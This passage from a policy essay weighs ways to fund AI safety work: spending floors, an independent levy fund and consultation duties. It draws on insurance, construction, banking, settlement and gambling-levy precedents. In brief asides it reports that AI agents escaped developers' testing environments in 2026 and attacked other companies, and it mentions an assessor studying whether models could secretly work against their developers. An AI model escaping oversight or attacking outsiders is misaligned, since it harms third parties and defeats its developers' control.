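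Relabelling doesn't explain the result either. Insurers could count programmes to improve quality as care, but these came to only about 1% of premiums, whereas the Chinese firms relabelled a quarter of their reported research. Insurers probably had less room to relabel because a medical claim is a payment to a hospital or doctor, who also has a record of it. When a developer moves chips between its own teams, no outside party has a record, so a safety floor would be easier to get around by relabelling than the insurance rule was.

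The extra spending was therefore mostly real, but its benefit to patients is unclear. Customers gained something if insurers covered more treatment or charged patients less for care, but hospitals gained if insurers merely negotiated less hard over prices. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the money had very likely reduced patients' out-of-pocket costs. The study did not measure patients' health. The government agency in charge nevertheless cites the refunds and the higher spending shares as signs of success. It estimates customers' savings by applying insurers' old spending shares to their present claims, which assumes the rule did not raise those claims.

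An AI spending floor would not distort profits in the same way, because a floor of 2% of revenue leaves a developer 98% for everything else and so gives it little reason to inflate its safety costs. But a developer below its floor has no reason to economise on safety work, because if its engineers halve the cost of a set of tests, it has to spend the savings on other safety work. There are also few experienced safety researchers, so if several developers had to multiply their safety budgets at once, they would bid up salaries before universities could train more people. Part of the additional spending would therefore buy no extra research.

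### Safety money on building sites

Building contractors compete on price, so one that skimps on scaffolding and training can bid lower. In 1996 Hong Kong's government introduced its Pay for Safety Scheme for public works. Under the scheme, bidders don't compete on the price of safety items, and the client pays for these items once the contractor has carried them out.

Chan, Chan and Choi, of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, count the scheme among the government's effective safety measures. But accident rates fell about as much across the whole construction industry as on public works. Government data show that the rate on public works fell by 70% between 1999 and 2005, from 56 accidents per 1,000 workers to 17. Over the same years, the rate for the whole industry fell by 71%, from 198 to 57.

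The gap between public and other sites also existed early on. According to the government's *Land, Public Works and Utilities*, the accident rate in public works was less than 30% of the industry's in the year to July 1997, when the scheme was about a year old. Public sites didn't pull further ahead as more contracts joined the scheme, which they should have done if it were the main reason for the improvement.

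That does not prove that the scheme failed. The industry figures include public sites, and contractors that worked for both public and private clients may have taken safer habits to their private jobs, which would hide a real effect. Hong Kong also introduced other measures at the same time, and their effects can't be separated from the scheme's using the industry total. A later edition of *Land, Public Works and Utilities* records 213 contracts in the scheme by the end of 1998, alongside a new programme of independent safety audits and more training for workers.

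A simple before-and-after comparison can badly mislead. The Hong Kong Urban Council heard that injuries on one government department's sites fell from 69 per 1,000 workers in 1994 to 48 in 1995, before the scheme began in 1996. If the scheme had started a year earlier, that 30% drop would have looked like its effect.

Injury rates also depend on what contractors report, and a contractor can leave a sprained wrist out of its records much more easily than a death. Among South Korea's 100 largest construction companies, the accident rate fell by 67% between 2006 and 2011 as they adopted certified safety management systems, while the rate of fatal accidents fell by only 10%. Either the companies prevented minor accidents much more successfully than deaths, or they stopped reporting many of the minor ones. In both cases, counting small incidents could overstate how well an AI safety floor prevents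 serious ones.

South Korea has gone further than Hong Kong by legally requiring construction clients to set aside money for safety. The amount depends on the type and cost of the project. *A roadmap to improve usage items to enhance the operational effectiveness* (Lim, Won and colleagues, 2023) explains that the labour ministry's rules specify in detail what the money may buy. It reports that earlier research concentrated on setting the rate and making the spending transparent, which are also the main difficulties with a floor for AI.

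The evidence that safety spending prevents accidents is weak. In South Korean data from 2021, workplaces where the client had strengthened both the safety budget and its inspections had an accident rate 15% below average. The lower rate may be due to the inspections rather than the budget, or to careful clients hiring careful contractors. A convincing study would compare similar sites that received different amounts for reasons unrelated to their safety, such as falling just above or below a cost threshold.

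*A Collaborative Model for Securing Occupational Safety and Health Management Costs* (Lee and Ham, 2025) examines a further problem, which subcontracting creates. A main contractor may receive the full safety payment and then hire the subcontractor with the lowest price, even though the subcontractor's workers face the danger. Frontier developers also hire outside specialists for safety work such as testing. A law could require developers to record how much money reached the testers, as well as how much they budgeted for testing.

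Under Hong Kong's scheme, unlike a spending floor, the client pays for the safety items, and only for those the contractor delivers. Legislators might want to copy this feature. A government that buys AI services could pay separately for security tests, at a price excluded from competitive bidding. This would affect only developers that wanted government contracts, but no one would have to define a spending percentage.

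### Security budgets at South Korean banks

South Korea's financial regulator once set minimum shares for computer security, which became known as the 5-5-7 rule. At least 5% of a financial firm's staff had to work in information technology, at least 5% of those had to work in security, and at least 7% of the technology budget had to go to security. A bank with 10,000 employees therefore needed 500 technology staff, only 25 of whom had to work in security.

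South Korea has since moved away from detailed rules for financial security. Asia Business Daily reported a December 2022 plan to write broad principles for staff, organisation and budgets into law, abolish the detailed provisions, and penalise firms after security failures. In February 2025 the regulator cut its detailed rules of conduct from 293 to 166, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

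The regulator objected that detailed rules made firms passive. Its vice chairman wanted firms to give up the idea of "exemption if only regulations are followed", Asia Business Daily reported. A bank that met its ratios could treat security as finished and, after a breach, argue that it had done everything the law required.

A safety floor could give AI developers the same argument. If California's attorney general sued a developer over an attack by its AI agents, the developer could point to the 25% of compute it had used for safety as evidence of reasonable care. The legislature could prevent this by stating that meeting the floor is not a defence to a claim for damages.

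South Korea's change of course is weaker evidence against floors than it may seem. The regulator criticised an attitude, and there appears to be no study of whether the ratios reduced breaches. Its new approach also relies on penalties after a failure. That can work for banks, which usually survive a breach and can improve afterwards, but it is less useful against a catastrophe.

### Spending duties in settlements

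A settlement can impose a spending floor on a single company after it has caused harm. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the American credit bureau Equifax. As part of a later settlement, the company agreed to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years. Any credit bureau would have spent heavily on security after such a theft, so measuring how much of the $1 billion was additional would require a credible estimate of what Equifax would have spent without the settlement.

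Boeing's case is better documented. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and American prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to deceive regulators about a system linked to the crashes. Boeing avoided prosecution in 2021 by promising, among other things, to improve its compliance. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had not met those obligations, as ch-aviation reports.

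Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. The plea deal, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) filed in July 2024, would have required it to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety programmes during its probation. Prosecutors described this as an average annual increase of about 75% over Boeing's planned 2024 spending on its compliance programme. They deserve credit for naming a baseline, which most floors lack. But the baseline covered only compliance, while the new money could also go to quality and safety, where an aircraft manufacturer already spends a great deal. Under that wording, Boeing could perhaps have counted some spending it had planned anyway.

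After Donald Trump returned to office, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. A new agreement in May 2025 still requires Boeing to invest the $455 million before its two-year term ends. That is about $228 million a year, or 0.3% of Boeing's 2024 revenue of $66.5 billion. A floor of 2% of that revenue would have been $1.3 billion.

Supervision became weaker. The plea deal called for the government to select a monitor, but the 2025 agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). Claims Journal (2025) reports that the consultant will still send findings directly to the government.

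A federal judge dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request. Some of the victims' families asked an appeals court to reverse the decision, but a panel of judges refused in March 2026. By 1 May, Boeing and the government were opposing review by the full court (Chiem, 2026, *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA*).

There is little evidence so far on whether the spending has made aircraft safer. The Seattle Times (2026) reports that the Justice Department told the court Boeing had made "meaningful improvements" to its compliance programmes, including changes in leadership. But the department was defending its own agreement, and better compliance programmes do not necessarily mean fewer defects. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the aviation regulator proposed a fine of $3.1 million in September 2025, but that was only four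 months into the agreement, too early to show much about its effect. Fatal crashes are too rare to settle the question within two years, so the defects that inspectors find in the factory would be a better measure.

The agreement also contains a small consultation duty. Boeing must have its board of directors meet the crash victims' families and their lawyers, if the families wish to attend, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The directors would hear directly from people harmed by Boeing's decisions, rather than through managers' summaries. But this single meeting comes years after those decisions and gives the families no part in future ones. If the meeting has taken place, neither Boeing nor the government appears to have published an account of what changed as a result.

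A federal court had already found that the Justice Department violated the families' rights by not consulting them before it made the 2021 agreement with Boeing. The court attributed the failure to a legal error, not bad faith, and left the agreement in place, so the families had a right to consultation but no remedy when it was violated.

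## Paying into an independent fund

Most of the spending floors described so far leave the company in charge of the money. Under a levy, a developer would pay a set amount each year into a fund, and a board it didn't control would choose the research. The invented developer, with revenue of $40 billion, would owe $800 million under a 2% levy. A floor at the same rate would cost it nothing extra, because it already puts $1.2 billion of compute into safety.

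A developer that pays into the fund gains almost nothing by relabelling its other work as safety work. It owes the $800 million whatever it calls its own projects, so no auditor has to classify the jobs it runs on its chips. The fund's board still needs a definition of safety work, but it applies that definition to proposals it is free to reject. Applicants will relabel their work too. A university laboratory, for example, can describe research on faster training as research on safer training, but it has to persuade the board.

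A levy doesn't guarantee additional research, though. The developer could cut its own safety work from $1.2 billion to $0.4 billion, leaving the total unchanged, with outsiders choosing how to spend two thirds of it. It probably wouldn't cut that far, because it still has to stop its products from misbehaving. A levy also charges a careful developer as much as a careless one with the same revenue, whereas a floor costs the careless one more.

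### Who pays, and on what base

One option is the tax on GPUs that Charles Jones has suggested, though his university's business school notes that he doesn't fully describe the policies he has in mind (Stanford GSB, 2026). Few companies sell advanced chips, so the tax would be fairly easy to collect, and it would apply even to a developer that trains a powerful model without selling anything. But hospitals, film studios and safety researchers would also pay it, because they buy the same chips, and a developer would pay nothing on chips it already owned.

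The economist Brian Albrecht thinks anyone who cares about output or deadweight loss should avoid taxing compute, according to *compute tax* (2026), Bayesian Investor's reply to him. Deadweight loss is the value lost when a tax stops purchases that were worth more than they cost. Bayesian Investor accepts that this loss would be significant and defends the tax only for an emergency in which ordinary taxes already raise nearly all they can and the government risks a debt spiral.

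That is no defence of a safety levy in normal times, but a small levy may not need one. If a 1% rise in the price of compute reduces purchases by about 1%, the usual approximation is

deadweight loss ≈ ½ × t² × B

where *t* is the tax rate and *B* is spending before the tax. On the invented developer's $30 billion compute bill, a 2% tax would raise about $600 million and waste about $6 million. A 20% tax would raise at most $6 billion and waste about $600 million. Albrecht's objection is therefore strong against a tax meant to replace much of a government's income and weak against one meant to pay for research. The formula also counts every cancelled purchase as a loss, which is wrong if some of that compute would have harmed outsiders.

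A third possible base is the number of tokens sold (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, mainly to protect government revenue as AI replaces workers. The tax would apply where customers use the model, so a developer couldn't escape it by moving its data centres abroad. A safety levy on this base would have a serious gap, because it would miss training and the developer's own internal agents. The attacks of 2026 began inside developers' testing environments, without a sale. Irwin and colleagues also discuss why a tax on computation might be preferable.

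Electricity is easier to measure than any of these. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But meters don't show how much of that electricity went to AI, and lawmakers must still decide whether the developer, the data centre's owner or the business using the model should pay.

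Revenue seems the best base for a levy, even though it is a poor base for setting minimum safety spending. Revenue is only weakly linked to dangerous research, but that matters less when the aim is only to raise money. A flat minimum charge could cover developers that train very large models but sell little. A conglomerate would still argue about how much of its revenue comes from AI.

Faivre and Cen also point out a political advantage. Congress can pass tax measures by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a supermajority in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A federal levy might therefore pass where a spending floor could not. But the Senate's rules for reconciliation exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Congress could probably use reconciliation to create the fund, but not to require developers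 to let the fund's researchers study unreleased models.

### Britain's gambling levy

Britain recently replaced voluntary payments by gambling operators with a levy. Their licences used to require them to contribute to research, education and treatment, but they chose the amount, according to the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator. Drink and Drugs News' *Government confirms compulsory levy for gambling operators* reports that some paid as little as £1 a year.

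Since April 2025 every licensed operator has had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of its gross gambling yield, which is roughly what it keeps after paying out winnings. The rate depends on the kind of gambling it offers. In December 2025 ministers told Parliament that the levy had raised just under £120 million in its first year, subject to final checks, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), which republishes the official record. The government had expected £90 million to £100 million.

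Half the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% (about £24 million) to research. The Gambling Commission collects the levy under the government's strategic direction, and public bodies decide what to commission. The health service handles treatment, a public health office handles prevention, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, handles most of the research. Under the old system, GambleAware, an operator-funded charity, oversaw the national treatment network. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister told Parliament in February 2025 that it was right for statutory bodies to make the key decisions, so that the money was spent appropriately.

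These arrangements make the funding independent of the companies but not of ministers, so an American AI fund built the same way would depend on whoever was in power.

Separating the money from the companies did not end the argument about their influence either. In August 2025 academics and campaigners criticised UKRI's plan for a £10 million gambling research centre because they feared researchers would be asked to study topics that suited the betting industry, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025). A company with no seat on a board can still benefit if the board funds research that doesn't threaten the company, such as studies of why some customers lack self-control, and neglects the design of the product. An AI fund could fail similarly by paying for many studies of how people misuse chatbots and few of whether a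 developer should have trained a particular model.

It is too early to say whether the levy has reduced gambling harm, and the government has promised a formal review within five years. So far, the compulsory charge has brought in money from companies that had been paying £1.

### Who chooses the research

AI already has two voluntary funds that pay for outside safety work, and the companies have some hold over both.

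The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with a little over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists the fund's backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists. The four companies also founded the Forum, an industry body. They had deliberately placed the fund with an independent organisation, the Meridian Institute. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over management of the fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Nothing suggests that the Forum has steered grants away from awkward subjects, but no law would stop it from doing so.

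The fund is also very small. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic alone used about $360 million of compute for safety in the first half of 2026, or the equivalent of the whole fund every five days. After two rounds of grants, the Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that formally controls OpenAI, could spend a thousand times as much. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had begun the year with only $14 million on hand. In 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Some of that would count towards a $25 billion commitment to curing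 diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report, says that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

Only part of this is for safety research. The $1 billion also covers medicine, jobs and community programmes, and the $25 billion has no published deadline. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants for biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people, but he did not say how much each area would get. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a separate $50 million given to 163 community organisations to explore how AI could help with local services,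 the arts and journalism.

The foundation can choose how quickly to pay out its money because it isn't a private foundation under American tax law. If it were, it would have to pay out about 5% of its investment assets a year, or more than $8 billion.

A harder problem is that the $167 billion consists of OpenAI shares and rights to more of them. If the foundation paid for research that persuaded regulators to delay OpenAI's next model, it would reduce its own wealth. Its directors may be willing to do that, but a fund meant to check developers shouldn't depend on their willingness. A public fund could unintentionally create the same conflict of interest. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would tax large AI companies once, in stock, to start a public wealth fund. If that kind of fund also paid for safety research, it would do best when the companies it was scrutinising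 did well. A safety levy should be collected in cash, and any money held in reserve should be invested outside AI.

Even if developers pay in cash, the law would still have to set rules for who can sit on the fund's board. The field is small, and many of the people best able to judge a proposal have worked for a developer or own shares in one. For example, Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI under human control, used to work at OpenAI and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The law could bar current employees and shareholders, but barring former ones too would leave a board that applicants could easily mislead. It could also have several bodies appoint members for fixed terms and require the board to publish its reasons for each large grant.

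The law must also specify who may receive the money. If developers could apply, they would get some of the levy back for research they might have done anyway, and they could again relabel other work as safety research. Universities and non-profits are the obvious recipients. Specialist companies are a harder case because developers pay several of them to test models, and a company that gets half its income from OpenAI may not want to use a grant for research that could embarrass OpenAI. Excluding these companies would shut out some of the most experienced testers, so the board might have to settle for making them disclose all their clients.

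### Access to models and compute

Outside researchers need a developer's permission to study its unreleased models, where the newest dangers appear first. A gambling researcher, by contrast, can interview gamblers without asking a bookmaker.

Developers can grant access when they want to. Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire will place researchers inside the company to study how the models work internally. But OpenAI chose the assessors and set the terms. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and thezvi argues that the November agreements fall short of that. A fund would need a legal right to place the researchers it selected, subject to security checks, because developers could otherwise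 refuse the ones they disliked.

Developers could accept only a limited number of outside teams, because each one is another way someone might steal a model. If the hypothetical developer accepted 20 teams of six, at $1 million a person, the teams would cost $120 million a year, or 15% of its levy. Most of the levy would have to fund research that doesn't need the developer's secrets, whether on released models, on models whose weights anyone can download, or on protecting hospitals and water systems.

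Outside researchers also need compute, and a developer could provide part of its levy as chips instead of cash. The developer would then have fewer chips for its other work. Cash grants partly return to the developers, because researchers spend some of the money on access to the developers' models. If researchers spent half of the $800 million that way, the developers would collect $400 million in sales.

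A developer that pays in compute could satisfy the levy for less than its full amount. If a chip-hour costs the developer $2 to provide and sells for $3, 100 million hours valued at the sale price would discharge $300 million of levy at a cost of $200 million. The law could avoid this by fixing the contribution in hours on a stated type of chip, available at stated times, so that the developer couldn't offer only old chips at night. A bigger worry is that a developer that hosts the experiments can watch them and slow them down, as METR found when it had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for a higher processing limit. The fund would do better to rent its own chips for research on public models and use the developer's systems only for research that can't be done elsewhere.

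It is still unclear whether researchers would gain more from compute than from money. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Resources* lists this question among those the new employee will study, along with how much AI access grantees can absorb and where diminishing returns begin. The foundation plans to negotiate with OpenAI for model access and to explore buying or renting compute from others.

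A mathematics scheme shows how funding can combine cash with support in kind. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science, have jointly committed $15 million in money and resources to help mathematicians understand results produced by AI. Simons distributes the funding, partly through an open call for proposals, while the two companies supply AI tools and compute to the researchers it supports. This division of labour seems sensible, but studying proofs doesn't threaten a company's product launch, as safety research might.

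### Spending billions well

The AI Safety Fund's second round of grants drew more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That was more than a $10 million fund could meet. But giving 100 applicants $1 million each would use only an eighth of what the hypothetical developer would owe each year under a 2% levy. Four such developers would owe $3.2 billion a year, over a third of the budget of the US National Science Foundation, which supports research across most of the sciences.

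More money would attract more applicants, including good researchers from other fields, but not within a year. The fund would also need people who understand AI to read the proposals, and Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with companies for such people. A board under pressure to spend all its money would pay more for the same researchers or approve weak projects.

A fund's board can hold money until a good proposal arrives, whereas a company under an annual floor must spend it by the end of the year. Waiting is risky if the danger is close, for the reasons that led Gan to favour early spending. A legislature short of money would also be tempted to take a large unspent balance, so the law should ringfence it, as Britain has done with the gambling levy. If contributions started at 0.25% of revenue, or $100 million a year from the invented developer, and rose on a published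 timetable, universities would have time to hire.

These limits favour splitting the obligation between the developer and the fund. Suppose the law required the invented developer to spend $7.5 billion a year on safety, with a tenth of that, $750 million, going to the fund. The developer would keep the research that needs daily work with its newest models. The fund could repeat the developer's experiments, build tests that every company has to take, and pay for research whose likely conclusion is that a product should not go on sale.

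Legislators would come under pressure to let developers deduct their in-house safety spending from the levy, because a company that does more safety work itself seems to need less outside help. But a developer would then save a dollar of levy for each dollar of ordinary research it relabelled as safety work, and the regulator would again have to inspect the developer's chips.

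## How a consultation duty works

An independent fund would let outsiders choose which safety research to pay for, but it would give them no say in what a developer trains or releases. A consultation duty would require the developer to hear their views on those decisions. Anyone drafting such a duty has to specify which decisions trigger it, whom the developer must consult, what it must tell them, how long they have to answer and what the developer must do with their answer. A bad choice on any of these points can make the consultation ineffective. For example, three months of consulting the right people achieves little if the developer tells them nothing useful.

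### Which decisions trigger it

A consultation duty triggered only by the release of a new model can take effect too late. Release is the obvious trigger because most outsiders first encounter the model then, but by that point the developer has paid for the training and perhaps promised the model to customers, so it has strong reasons not to change its mind. Harm can also happen before release. The AI agents that attacked other companies in 2026 escaped from developers' tests, which such a duty would not have covered.

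Consultation before a large training run could still change the developer's plan. This trigger is easy to define, since SB 53 already covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At that stage, though, nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A hospital could ask for advance warning of a model that finds flaws in software, but it couldn't say how much warning it needed until somebody had tested the model.

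Developers also use models in their own research before releasing them. The law could require consultation before a developer lets a new model access the open internet or start other agents without a person's approval, since those steps expose outsiders to the model.

A developer can also make an existing model more dangerous by weakening its safeguards. If the law ignored this, a developer could consult on a cautious release and loosen the misuse classifiers a month later without consulting again. But requiring consultation on every adjustment might mean sending new papers to the people consulted every few days. A workable rule might let the developer tighten any safeguard at once, but require consultation before it loosens one that its published safety framework relies on. The law would also have to stop developers from avoiding consultation by calling a new model an update. SB 53's rules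 on publishing information about new models also cover substantially modified versions of old ones, and a consultation duty could copy that wording.

### Choosing whom to hear

A frontier model may affect almost everyone, and a developer left to choose among them would probably choose people who like it.

Organised groups, such as hospital associations and consumer charities, employ people who understand the subject and can follow a developer from one model to the next. But their influence depends heavily on money and contacts. DSA Observatory (2026) examined civil society groups that try to influence how large online platforms manage risk under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Some lacked the money to travel to meetings or do research, and many joined coalitions to gain access. Several alternated between working with platforms and regulators and criticising them from outside. Groups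 that want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

Elected worker representatives have a clearer claim to speak for the people they represent, because workers can vote them out. A developer's staff know a lot about its models, but many own its shares. The workers most likely to lose their jobs to AI are employed elsewhere, and no election covers all of them.

Choosing panel members at random gives every citizen the same chance of a seat and makes it hard for a developer to pick people who favor it. But random selection is much worse at finding the people in most danger. On a random panel of 100, a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 63% chance of getting at least one seat, while a group that makes up 0.01%, as the engineers who run water systems might, has a 1% chance. Panel members also need time to learn the subject, and whoever writes their briefing papers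 can steer them. A panel is therefore better at judging how much risk the public should accept than at spotting a particular danger.

Specialists are better at spotting dangers, but knowing how a virus spreads doesn't entitle a biologist to decide how much risk other people should bear.

It seems best to match the participants to the question. A randomly selected panel could consider a developer's general policy, and organised groups could comment on particular models. Specialists could check the developer's claims in both cases. A regulator should draw up the invitation list, since a developer that controls the list can influence the advice by choosing who gives it.

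Unpaid consultation favours people whose employers let them attend. Paying 100 panel members $300 a day for four days would cost $120,000, which is trivial compared with a $30 billion compute bill. The regulator should set the fees and bill the developer, as with auditors.

In a 2020 paper on machine learning, Mona Sloane and colleagues pointed out that people already do a great deal of unpaid and unrecognised work for AI systems, such as labelling images to prove to a website that they are human. They also warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look more legitimate without giving them real influence. A developer could be accused of this if it collected hundreds of comments, thanked everybody and released its model unchanged. But a developer acting in good faith might do the same if the objections were weak, so outsiders would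 need to see its reasons to tell the difference.

### Information and time

A water company can't give useful advice unless it knows what kinds of equipment a model can break into and how quickly. But publishing a full account of how the model does this would help criminals. The developer could publish a summary and show the test results to a few representatives who had signed confidentiality agreements. Those representatives couldn't then fully explain their objections to the members they represented. If the developer's shares traded publicly, the representatives would also have to avoid trading on what they had learned.

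The EU's corporate sustainability due diligence directive, as adopted in 2024, contains a sensible compromise. The people consulted can make a reasoned request for more information, and a company that refuses must give its reasons in writing.

Finding time for a consultation is harder. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later, so a 30-day consultation would have taken half the interval. If preparing papers and answering comments had each taken another week, a consultation that did not delay the release would have run as follows.

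| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 |
| 9 August | It starts preparing papers on Opus 5.5 |
| 16 August | Consultation opens |
| 15 September | Consultation closes |
| 22 September | Anthropic publishes its answer and releases Opus 5.5 |

Anthropic would have had to start on the papers 16 days after releasing the previous model, quite possibly before it had finished testing the new one. If it had waited until Opus 5.5 was ready on 22 September, the release would have been delayed by 44 days, to 5 November.

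Such a delay wouldn't necessarily make releases less frequent, because a developer can train its next model while it consults on the current one. The people consulted would have more trouble keeping up. If four developers each released a model every 60 days, they would hold about 24 consultations a year, with an average of two open at once.

Much of the consultation could happen earlier, because many of the same decisions come up with every model. A developer could consult once a year on its safety framework, including which test results would stop a release, how much warning hospitals should get about a model that finds security flaws, and what would justify loosening a safeguard. An individual model would then need its own consultation, perhaps a week long, only if its test results fell outside that framework. Someone other than the developer would need the power to decide that they did,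 or these extra consultations would rarely happen. Urgent repairs to a safeguard shouldn't wait for any consultation.

### What force the answer carries

In the weakest form of consultation, the developer can ignore the advice without explaining why. Requiring it to respond publicly with reasons would add little burden, and the record could matter in court. A developer that had rejected a water company's written warning about an attack would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The developer's lawyers would therefore try to keep its answers vague, so the law should require a specific answer to each main objection.

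A power to delay releases would make developers take objections more seriously. Suppose a new model would add 6% to the invented developer's $40 billion of annual revenue, or $200 million a month. A group that could hold up the release for a month could get the developer to accept quite expensive precautions. It could also demand things unrelated to safety, such as free use of the model. Giving the power to a regulator would be safer, and the regulator could use it when a group produced evidence of serious harm.

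Requiring consent is stronger still, but when a model affects almost everyone, somebody will always refuse. The law would therefore need a body that could consent on everyone's behalf by majority vote, and that body would do the work of a legislature or a regulator.

A vote on the developer's board may give outsiders little power, since one outside director among nine can lose every vote by eight to one. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American urban programmes, described this problem in 1969 when she ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder, from lowest to highest: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She classed consultation as tokenism because people could speak but had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. Her examples of placation included giving a few hand-picked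 poor people seats on boards where the other members could outvote them.

By Arnstein's standard, a duty to respond is still tokenism, while a power to delay is closer to partnership. But she was writing about programmes meant to serve poor neighbourhoods, and the residents had a strong claim to control those programmes. The people a developer consults may have a weaker claim. An association of business customers with a veto, for example, might block a safeguard that slowed their software. Given how participants are now chosen, a duty to respond, backed by a regulator's power to impose a short delay, seems about the most that can be justified for a frontier model.

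### What EU law requires

EU law already contains several provisions on consulting people outside a company, and small differences in wording greatly affect their strength.

| Provision | Who consults | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 35(9) | Organisations planning high-risk uses of personal data | They must seek people's views "where appropriate" |
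| DSA, recital 90 | Very large platforms and search engines | They should involve users, affected groups, experts and civil society, where appropriate |
| AI Act, recital on Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI | They "could" involve stakeholders, where appropriate |
| Parliament's draft Article 29a of the AI Act | All but small and medium-sized users of high-risk AI | They would have had to involve affected groups as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies |
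| Due diligence directive, as amended in 2026 | Very large companies | They must consult stakeholders at three stages |

The GDPR's consultation provision, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, applies when an organisation assesses the risks of a planned use of personal data. It protects commercial interests and security, so a developer can cite either as a reason to disclose little. A regulator can fine a company that carries out the assessment incorrectly up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The provision already applies to some of frontier developers' work, such as training on users' conversations, but it covers the use of personal data, not whether the finished model can attack a hospital.

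Nobody appears to have counted how often companies seek people's views under Article 35(9). Companies don't have to publish their assessments, so an outsider would have trouble counting. In 2026 the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, adopted a template for the assessments that includes a section for the views of the people concerned or their representatives. The template should at least help regulators notice when a company hasn't sought any.

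The DSA offers slightly more evidence, because platforms have to publish their risk assessments and information about any consultations they held. Recital 90 creates no duty, since recitals only help courts to interpret a law. In a joint statement in November 2024, the digital rights organisation CDT (2024) and other groups asked platforms to report whom they had consulted, when, and how they had responded. The European non-profit law centre ECNL (2026) reviewed the assessments in March 2026 and still could not tell how consultation had informed the results. The reports often run to more than 100 pages, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*. ECNL is not neutral, since it wants more consultation, but a platform could answer its complaint by naming one decision that a consultation had changed. The reviews don't show how many platforms consulted anyone.

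Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI, such as public bodies, to assess its effect on people's rights. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 27*, requires them to identify the groups their system is likely to affect and the specific risks to each. They can do this without speaking to anyone in those groups. Only a recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, invites them to involve stakeholders.

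The assessment was among the most contentious parts of the Act, according to Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University. The Commission had left it out of its original proposal, Parliament added it, and member states contested the addition. Parliament's version, the draft Article 29a that AWO (2023) analysed for campaigners, included the six-week reply period, but the final compromise dropped it. ENNHRI's *Statement on ensuring effective Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025), from Europe's national human rights institutions, still calls stakeholder engagement essential to the assessments. Article 27 doesn't yet apply, so there is no record of compliance. Either version would mostly have missed frontier developers, because the assessment falls on the organisation that uses a system, not the one that trained the model.

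The due diligence directive comes closest to a firm duty, but the EU weakened it before any company had to comply. *Breakdown* (2025), a comparison based on the provisional deal of December 2025, reports that the changes narrowed the definition of a stakeholder and cut the stages that require consultation from five to three. The European Commission first proposed dropping two stages, including the decision to suspend or end a business relationship. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be the decision to withdraw a model. The EU adopted the changes in February 2026 as *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026). ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, complains that the Commission proposed them without meaningful stakeholder consultation.

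European companies now fall under the directive only if they have at least 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover of €1.5 billion, according to Noerr's *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*. Companies based elsewhere fall under it if their sales within the EU reach €1.5 billion. The invented developer would pass that mark if a twentieth of its revenue came from the EU, and would then have to comply from July 2029. But the directive would do little for someone attacked by a customer's AI agent, because it deals mainly with harm from a company's own operations and its suppliers, and much less with what customers do with its products.

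### The La Poste judgments

French courts have had to decide what a company must do to show that it involved people in a decision. France's 2017 "duty of vigilance" law requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide to publish a plan for preventing serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan must include a map of the risks and a mechanism for reporting them. The law encourages companies to draw up the whole plan with their stakeholders, but it requires them to establish the reporting mechanism "en concertation" (in consultation) with their representative trade unions.

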